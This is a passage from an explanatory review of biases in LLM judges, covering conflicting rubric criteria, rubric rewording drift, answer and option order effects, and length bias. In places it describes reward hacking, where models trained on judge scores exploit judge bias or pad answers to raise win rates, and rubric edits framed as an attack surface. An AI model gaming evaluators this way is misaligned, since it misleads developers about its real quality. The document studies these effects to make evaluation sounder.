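Pan and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. In 23 pairs, all four people agreed which answer was better on each criterion, but the criteria favored different answers. Four reasoning judges received the Pareto rule and scored these pairs themselves, with the answers in both orders. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid outputs, Qwen3-8B in 25 of 46, Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46, and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29.

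All of these verdicts followed the rule, given the judge's own scores. The judges scored the criteria differently from the people, and by the judges' scores one answer was no worse than the other on any criterion. When GPT-6.1-sol received the human scores instead, it named no winner in any of the 46 prompts. A halo effect could produce this pattern if the judge's overall impression of an answer changed its criterion scores enough to remove the conflict before the rule applied. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that a judge can follow the aggregation rule perfectly and still settle the disputed choice through its criterion scores.

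The same 23 pairs show that people also differ in how they choose a winner when the guideline leaves it open. In seven of them, raters who agreed on which option each criterion favored chose opposite overall winners. In four, this happened even between raters who also agreed on how much each criterion favored it. It never happened in the pairs without a conflict. Some of these comparisons therefore have no single human verdict for a judge to match.

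Pan and colleagues also ran a test on MultiPref without a judge. They applied the Pareto rule to each rater's own criterion scores and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. The result contradicted the preference in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). This rose to 780 (28.8%) when they replaced the rater's own scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, and using only one other rater's scores gave a similar figure. One person's scores are therefore a poor guide to another person's preference, even when the rule is applied correctly, and there is no obvious reason why a judge's scores should do better.

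HUMAINE, a larger dataset of 30,425 human comparisons on four criteria, shows roughly how common open cases are. The Pareto rule decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Where it decided and the rater had an overall choice, the two disagreed only 0.9% of the time. Limiting each criterion's weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 settled another 2.5%, all three-to-one conflicts, in which raters chose against the majority of criteria 3.9% of the time. The published counts imply that raters did so about 13% of the time in two-to-one conflicts. People who score criteria and then pick a winner therefore mostly side with the majority too. This makes the judges' habit look less arbitrary, though in a minority of cases one criterion outweighed the others and counting criteria would give the wrong result.

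### Rewording a guideline without changing its criteria

The wording of a guideline can also change verdicts while its criteria stay the same. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) calls this rubric-induced preference drift. An earlier preprint, *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), defines it by two conditions. The judge performs as well as before, within a small tolerance, on the benchmark that developers use to check the guideline. Its preferences also move systematically away from a fixed reference, by more than a set margin, on another set of questions called the target domain. Across several datasets and models, edits that looked like natural refinements cut accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9% while benchmark performance held steady.

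The researchers were looking for edits with this effect, so 27.9% shows how far a judge can drift rather than the effect of an average rewording. Such drift is still a problem for anyone who checks a revised guideline by rerunning the usual benchmark. The benchmark may miss the drift because it tests a guideline only on the comparisons it contains. If most of those have a clear winner, a judge can give nearly the same verdicts under both wordings and still settle conflicts differently elsewhere.

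A judge can also respond too little to what a guideline means. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed single criteria from a medical benchmark without changing the answers, which should turn passes into fails and fails into passes. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. When they kept the criterion and swapped an answer meant to satisfy it for one meant to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Their only judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, so some pairs may not have been true opposites despite a manual check. Still, the rates are low enough to doubt that this judge followed the criteria closely.

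Drift spreads further when developers train on the verdicts. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, judges with reworded guidelines produced preference labels for training other models, and those models took on the same shift in behaviour. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simple model of how a judge's bias enters training when its score is the reward:

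score = true quality + bias + noise

A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's bias but not its noise, because only bias has a consistent direction. If the judge counts how many criteria a response passes, the model can earn more reward by passing several easy criteria at the expense of one that matters. Correcting the guideline after training doesn't change what the model has already learned.

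### Whose fault is the gap?

When a prompt forbids a choice and the judge makes it anyway, the judge is at fault, and reasoning mostly fixes the problem. It is harder to blame the judge when the guideline's authors ask for a winner but don't say how to settle conflicts, because the judge must then decide that itself or decline to answer. It is still fair to expect the judge to state the premise it used.

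Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that adding rules to a guideline cannot make it settle every case, because someone must still decide which rule takes precedence in the case at hand. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how often principles leave the choice open. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, to pairs of answers from two safety datasets. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Making them more specific would reduce the conflicts but leave more pairs to which no principle applies.

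Buyl and colleagues compare a model's freedom to choose the winner with the discretion of courts. Legal theorists accept that discretion as unavoidable, provided that it is consistent, reasoned and open to review. A bare verdict that A is better meets none of those conditions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that people and institutions also routinely decide what ambiguous terms mean, but a court's interpretation has an identifiable author and can be appealed. A model applies its own interpretation at scale without such safeguards, which shifts power over meaning towards the companies that build and deploy it.

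This matters more because models do not always resolve conflicts between principles as people do. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in a conflict, then counted the pairs of principles that a model and the human annotators ranked in opposite order. Random rankings would differ on about half the pairs. On one dataset, GPT-4o differed from the annotators on 35% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. On the other, the three models differed from the annotators on 16% to 25%. The human labels are an imperfect standard, since annotators on the first dataset went against a consensus of the principles 29% of the time. GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured, so some of those disagreements may be due to its errors.

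Clarifying a guideline's wording is not enough if nobody checks it against what people want. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found the clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 from 0.577, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard set in advance. *PReMISE* (2026) used human preference data to select the criteria, and judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

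Getting the weights from people is difficult too. Pan and colleagues inferred permitted weights for 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier choices by each. These weights settled 110 more comparisons. Raters had a clear preference in 106 of those, and in 16 of the 106 their preference contradicted the result.

A more modest aim is to make the premise visible. *Open Rubric System* (2026) requires the judge to declare its criteria and weights before scoring, and a step outside the judge computes the result. The judge still chooses the weights for each pair, but a reader can see them and object. The alternative is to let the judge decline and pass the open cases to people. On HUMAINE, the strict Pareto rule would leave about 6,700 of the 30,425 comparisons without a winner, some of them simple ties. Passing these to people would create a lot of the human work that the method is meant to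 avoid.

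## The order of the answers and of the rubric's options

In the conflicts where Pan and colleagues' criteria split evenly, any judge that named a winner chose the answer shown first. Order can also sway a judge when the guideline gives a reason to prefer one answer.

### The 2023 swap test

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, producing 80 pairs of similar answers. Three judges compared every pair in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs whose result stayed the same after the swap. The other pairs count as favouring the first or second position, apart from a few unreadable outputs.

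The prompt labelled the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so a judge might be responding to the label rather than the answer's position. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the assistants renamed.

| Judge | Names | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Original | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Changed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
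| GPT-3.5 | Original | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Changed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | Original | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Changed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

Changing the assistants' names hardly affected GPT-4's results, so GPT-4 was responding to position. But much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". All three judges had instructions in their prompt to ignore both order and names.

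One published example shows how the order of the answers can affect the way a judge applies the written criteria. GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and wider in its range of topics. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one for the same reasons. Level of detail is one of the criteria in the prompt, so either explanation alone looks like a correct application of the criteria, and the bias becomes visible only when the answers are swapped.

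### Close answers are more exposed

The 2023 pairs were a hard test because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, it was more consistent when the models differed more in ability. Its consistency was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. By subject, judges were consistent on 86% of maths and coding comparisons, but only 42% of writing comparisons and 36% of humanities comparisons. Zheng and colleagues add that the confident verdicts in maths and coding were often wrong.

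In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the swap test to 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark. To check whether the reversals were just noise, they first asked a sample of questions three times with the answers in the same order and recorded how often each judge gave its most frequent choice. The strongest judges scored above 0.95. A judge that picked between two options at random would average 0.75, because at least two of three choices always match, but 0.95 is still too high for noise to explain most of the reversals.

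On MT-Bench, consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To see which way the inconsistent verdicts leaned, let p₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and p₂ the share in which it picks whichever comes second. Then

consistency = 1 − p₁ − p₂

preference fairness = p₂ − p₁

Shi and colleagues' longer formula for preference fairness reduces to this difference, which runs from −1, when the first answer always wins, to 1, when the second always does. Both numbers are needed, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show. Its consistency was similar on MT-Bench (0.82) and DevBench (0.76), but its preference fairness was 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench. Its reversals on MT-Bench were split almost evenly between the first and second answers, while nearly all of those on DevBench favoured the second.

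Judges were more consistent when the quality gap between the answers was larger, whereas the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt had little effect. However, part of this result follows from how the gap was measured. It was calculated from the judges' own win rates, with every inconsistent pair counted as half a win for each side. A judge that is inconsistent on every pair therefore produces a win rate of 50% and a measured gap of zero, even if one set of answers is much better. The LLaMA-13B comparison is better evidence, because separate tests had shown that model to be weaker. It scored 47.0 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0.

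A large gap in quality between two answers reduces position bias only if the judge can detect the gap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where the questions are hard but one answer is objectively correct. When the answers were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the JudgeBench labels about 96% of the time, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Judges seem to rely on position when they can't tell which answer is better, either because the answers are close or because the question is too hard for them.

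### Why the recent figures disagree

Soumik calls position bias negligible in current judges and suggests that better instruction tuning has removed it. The evidence is the test with identical answers, in which the judge may declare a tie. The signed bias score for the first position was at most 0.04 for all five judges.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, including the same five, on ordinary MT-Bench pairs in both orders. They measured bias as |P(first wins) − 0.5|. If the first answer wins 60% of the time and the second 40%, this gives 0.10, while Soumik's score gives 0.20, so the table doubles their figures to match his scale. The last column comes from Soumik's test on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. It shows how much accuracy each judge lost when Soumik had it judge each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent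 verdicts as ties.

| Judge | Identical answers | MT-Bench pairs, doubled | Accuracy lost on LLMBar, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ≤ 0.04 | 0.004 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ≤ 0.04 | 0.016 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | ≤ 0.04 | 0.090 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ≤ 0.04 | 0.114 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ≤ 0.04 | 0.250 | 1.5 |

The doubling is exact only if the total excludes ties. If ties are included, a judge that picks each side 40% of the time and declares a tie 20% of the time would score 0.10 on Norman and colleagues' measure, even though it favors neither side.

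Even so, the test with identical answers can't show that position bias has gone. Zheng and colleagues ran the same check in 2023, and their judges always declared a tie. Claude-v1 would therefore have shown no position bias on this test, even though it favoured the first of two similar answers in 75% of pairs. A judge that recognises identical answers may still favour one position when the answers differ slightly.

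The LLMBar column is further evidence of this. A tie is always wrong on that benchmark, so the swap lowers accuracy whenever a judge is right in one order and changes its verdict in the other. GPT-4o did this in at least roughly 11% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.5 points of accuracy although it had almost no net bias on MT-Bench. A judge can reverse its verdict often and still have a net bias near zero if the reversals in each direction roughly cancel out.

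Two judges in Norman and colleagues' study scored above 0.10 before doubling: Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B at 0.192. Both were also among the most repeatable, with test–retest reliability of 0.988 and 0.992, where 1 is perfect. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly, so bias and high repeatability can occur together, though the paper calls this a paradox. High repeatability does rule out noise as the main explanation for their lean. Twelve of the 21 judges scored below 0.05, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.083 and 0.094, but with their built-in reasoning switched off, so they may do better in normal use.

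A judge with little order bias on one task can have a strong bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and found 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on order. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of these comparisons, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 comparisons to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, was close to neutral. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but Shi and colleagues also found that the direction of the bias can change with the task.

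An inconsistency rate is harder to interpret than a net lean because it includes noise, and few of the position studies compare it with how often two runs in the same order disagree.

### Order effects when there is only one answer

Grading one answer at a time removes the order of the answers, but the rubric's options still have an order. For example, a judge that scores an egg recipe from 1 to 5, using a list that describes each score, is choosing one of five options, much as in a multiple-choice test. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether an option's position in the list affects the judge's choice.

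People tend to write such lists from 1 to 5, so a judge that often picks the last option may simply be seeing good answers. Xu and colleagues therefore had each judge score every answer under ten orderings: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of the reverse. Each score appears exactly twice in each place. If a recipe deserves a 4, a judge that follows the descriptions will pick each place in the list 20% of the time. On SummEval, six open-weight judges came out as follows:

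| Judge | Picks first option | Picks last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single layout avoids it for all models. Changing only the order of the rubric's options changed which candidate answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. This matters for training methods that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

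Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores. Feuer and colleagues' Arena-Hard prompt always put style last, just before the overall verdict, and this result makes it more plausible that the placement affected their figures. It doesn't show by how much, because Xu and colleagues used different judges and didn't ask for an overall verdict.

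Xu and colleagues reorder the rubric's options but keep each number with its description. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* changes which number goes with which description, so that "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent". This resembles the 2023 renaming check, which changed the assistant's name rather than the number.

The study covers seven judges on five benchmarks, or 35 configurations. In 30 of them, reversing the numbers reduced agreement by more than 0.02 beyond the disagreement between two ordinary runs. In 25, the whole confidence interval was above that threshold. The comparison with ordinary runs makes a large difference:

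| Judge on SummEval | Same scale twice | Reversed scale | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

The two judges have similar raw agreement after the reversal, but their disagreements have different sources. Gemma-4-31B reproduces its own scores almost perfectly when the numbers stay the same, whereas most of GPT-5.4's disagreement occurs even without a change. Larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to the reversal. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more sensitive than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks.

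Higher numbers mean better in most grading scales, so a judge may follow that convention even when the guideline reverses it. The reversed scale would then be an unusually hard test, and the excess disagreement would overstate the errors under an ordinary scale. Even so, the judge would be relying partly on the usual meaning of a 5 instead of only on the guideline's definition.

Listing the rubric's options in the usual ascending order isn't always the most accurate choice, either. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared that order with a random one by measuring the rank correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores. With the random order, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on one benchmark rose from 0.57 to 0.60, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B's correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on another benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

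### What a position swap corrects

Zheng and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and record a tie when the two verdicts disagree. This corrects the advantage that a model gains from appearing first more often than its rivals. If the judge responds only to position, every comparison becomes a tie. Assigning the order at random requires half as many judgments and also balances the advantage over many comparisons, but position can still bias each individual verdict.

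When a judge reverses itself after the swap, you still don't know which answer was better. For this reason, Shi and colleagues argue that counting inconsistency as a tie is practical but does not mitigate the bias. Whether the ties help depends on the data. On MT-Bench, where human raters also declare ties, the swap raised agreement with the raters for all five of Soumik's judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. On LLMBar, the swap lowered accuracy for all five.

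The ties also pull models towards the middle of a ranking. *OSCAR* (2026) works out a related distortion for statistical models that estimate how sensitive each judge is to quality. Suppose the probability that the first answer wins is

P = σ(γd + β)

where d is the first answer's lead in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity, β is its lean towards the first position, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take γ = 1, a quality difference of 1 and a strong lean of β = 4. The better answer wins 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second, so over both orders it wins 52%. An analysis that leaves out position would conclude that the judge is almost guessing, with a sensitivity of 0.08, although its true sensitivity is 1. *OSCAR* includes β in the model, which lets the analysis recover information from verdicts that the tie rule would discard.

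β can be estimated because the same two answers appear in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that position bias is an exception in this respect. A bias tied to the answers themselves stays the same when their order is swapped, so correcting for it depends on the analyst's assumptions rather than on a measurement of the judge.

Reducing reversals avoids some of these drawbacks. Soumik combined the swap with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with human raters on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt. The same examples made GPT-3.5 switch from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. The later section "Telling the judge to ignore a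 cue" covers prompts that simply tell the judge to disregard order, including those in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026).

For score options, the equivalent of swapping two answers is averaging scores over several orderings of the options. Xu and colleagues compared the average over ten balanced orderings with the average over ten repeats of the usual one, so that both reduced noise by averaging the same number of judgments. The balanced average correlated better with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, with the largest gains for strongly biased judges. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Averaging scores from an ordinary and a reversed scale takes one extra run, and *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reports that it reduced dependence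 on the numbering without lowering agreement with people.

None of these remedies corrects a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its length. A judge that always picks the longer of two answers will pick it in both orders, so swapping their positions won't reveal the bias.

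## The length of the answer

A test for length bias has to change the text itself. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

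Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 always declared a tie between identical answers, but they mostly preferred an answer that repeated its list in other words. The test is small, and doubling a list is a crude way to pad an answer. When a real answer is longer, it is usually because it adds an example, a caveat or a second method, and some of these additions are useful.

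### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 user instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers did not correct for length at first, because people had also tended to prefer longer answers in the data the designers analysed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that a model could raise its win rate a lot just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what each win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

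They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms, one each for the model, the length difference and the question:

P = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

P is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, and σ is again the logistic function. θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. γ is the difficulty of the question, and ψ is how much the model's results depend on it. The function tanh keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so additional length has less effect as the difference grows.

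The corrected win rate comes from setting d to zero, which removes the length term, and averaging the new predictions over all questions. Suppose a model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76. With two questions, one that suits the model and one that doesn't, the calculation is as follows:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Win rate |
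|---|---|---|---|
| Question term | +0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Sum with the length term | 0.86 | −0.14 | |
| Predicted preference | 70% | 47% | 58% |
| Sum without the length term | 0.10 | −0.90 | |
| Predicted preference | 52% | 29% | 41% |

The model appears to beat the baseline but would lose to it at equal length. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, the length term would rise only from 0.76 to 0.96.

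To see how easily a developer could exploit the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues prompted models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Win rate, terse to wordy | Corrected win rate, terse to wordy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
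| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The correction removes most of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1 the gap narrows only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it widens from 5.4 to 6.2. The correction also raises these models' win rates, so the effect of the prompt shrinks relative to the win rate for all five models. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a model that tries to give more detail may write a better answer.

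The corrected ranking also matches Chatbot Arena's human votes more closely. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while a fine-tuned version of Mistral's open model, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped eight.

### Length or information?

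Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly respond to something that comes with length. They split the quality that a judge perceives, and therefore the win rate, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of its length, and depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how much the text contains that the question doesn't already determine). Information mass normally grows with length.

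In the main experiments, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, served as the baseline and judged the results, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50%. Pasting the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, lowered the win rate to below 50%. The win rate also fell well below 50% when the prompt asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, with information mass held roughly constant. Asking for thorough coverage raised it to 65.8%, while asking for only the most crucial points lowered it to 16.0%.

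This judge didn't pick the triple copy, even though it was the longest answer, so its preference for longer answers can't be a preference for length alone. That explanation can't be ruled out for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, which did favor repetitive lists.

A judge may prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Whether this is a bias depends on the guideline and the question. If a user asks only how to boil an egg until the yolk is firm, an answer could also explain how to adjust the time at high altitude, how long the eggs keep and why older eggs peel more easily. If the guideline lists level of detail as a criterion, the judge has some basis for rewarding these additions. If it requires a direct answer, the judge is applying an unwritten criterion, even though it is responding to content rather than word count. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide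 whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer hundreds of words long, while people preferred a much shorter one.

The split between desirability and information mass also explains less than it seems to. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept the answer, which is close to what the theory is meant to explain. They attribute the triple copy's loss to poor consistency, but a judge that disliked unnecessary length would produce the same result. Entropy can't distinguish a useful fact from an irrelevant one.

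### Why the 2026 figures disagree

Two studies from 2026 tested the same five judges for length bias and got very different results. Soumik used the padded pairs and the signed bias score described earlier, where a positive score means the judge favours the longer answer. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | Padded pairs, minimal prompt | Padded pairs, elaborate prompt | MT-Bench correlation |
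|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

On the cut pairs, all five judges preferred the longer, more complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models therefore reward both completeness and filler. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured answers without filler, but −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50 and may be chance.

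Soumik's elaborate prompt combines a position swap, step-by-step reasoning and five criterion scores. It raised the preference for length in four of the five judges, even though the ties that a swap produces should pull the score towards zero. The criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, so judges might be crediting elaboration under those headings. This can't fully explain the increase, because asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without the criteria raised its score from −0.04 to +0.26.

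Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padded answers in Soumik's pairs, but 16 of the 50 came out shorter than the originals. The score still counts a preference for whichever answer is longer, which in those 16 pairs is the original.

Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They suggest that length has become much less of a practical concern, but warn that they tested only one guideline and one measure. Their method also differs in important ways from Soumik's. MT-Bench answers come from different models and vary in quality, so there is no reason to expect a correlation of zero from an unbiased judge. If the better answers tend to be longer, a judge that ignores length will still produce a positive correlation, and a judge with a mild bias against length could produce a correlation of zero. Without human verdicts on the same pairs as a baseline, you can't tell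 which value would indicate a bias.

The figures are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, random variation would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction (1/√2391), or about 0.014 if each order counts as a separate observation. Every judge's correlation is below both values, and 17 of the 21 are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results aren't independent, but the way the correlations were calculated could also have produced such a tight cluster. The paper doesn't explain how it coded ties or swapped orders. For instance, if the verdicts were recorded by position but the length difference kept its original sign after the swap, any preference for length would cancel out across the two orders.

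*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares how often judges and human annotators chose the longer answer in 2,205 pairs of natural answers in seven languages. Ten of the twelve judges chose it more often than the annotators did. Norman and colleagues' study included four of the twelve, and at least two of those four must be among the ten. The use of natural answers alone therefore doesn't explain the near-zero correlations.

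The newest judges seem to penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on 500 pairs of correct, complete answers, one clearer than the other. They measured how many verdicts changed after padding, beyond the number that changed when the judge saw the same prompt again. When the better answer was padded, all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, switched away from it often enough to count as a bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding instead.

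This effect is easy to miss because the older benchmark that supplied the pairs pads only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding still rejects that answer, so its verdict doesn't change and it looks unbiased. The changed verdicts may not be wrong, however, because the better answer's only advantage was its clarity, which padding can destroy. Lukassen and colleagues didn't have people check whether the padded answer was still better.

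A judge that dislikes padding may still favour longer answers in ordinary use. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a guideline score 0.59 points higher. The study compared answers to the same question under the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. On a set of medical conversations, the improvement in rank was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. The longer answers may contain more medical content, which would fit Hu and colleagues' explanation.

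Whether longer answers score higher or lower also depends on the task. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-5 graded replies to customer complaints. With the model and scenario held fixed, longer replies scored lower on every measure of fairness, most clearly on how well the agent treated the customer. An upset customer may reasonably want a shorter reply than a doctor with a clinical question.

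### What the correction may wrongly remove

AlpacaEval's regression treats length as if it could change while the rest of the answer stayed the same. Suppose a model gives the cooking time only in its longer egg recipes, and the judge prefers those recipes because they include it. The regression has no term for whether the time is present, so it attributes the wins to length and removes them, just as it would if the longer recipes had won because of padding.

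Dubois and colleagues estimate φ separately for each model from that model's own answers, so a tendency for more accurate models to write longer answers doesn't enter φ directly. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found such a tendency, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between length and accuracy. The paper attributes this to the models' capability, since GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while the wordiest model averaged about 2,320. A correction based only on differences between models would have penalised the stronger ones.

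Hu and colleagues compared the corrected win rate with human verdicts on answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under three prompts. The third prompt asked for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed.

| Prompt | Human raters | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

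In all three cases, the correction moved the result away from the human verdicts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable, but the two groups want to measure different things. Dubois and colleagues want to rank models without a model's rank depending on whether someone told it to write more. The same model wrote all of these answers, so a corrected win rate near 50% is roughly what they were aiming for. Hu and colleagues want to know which answers people prefer, and for that purpose 49.4% is badly wrong. Human preferences aren't a neutral standard, because people may also favour length for its own sake (see "The same cues shown to human raters").

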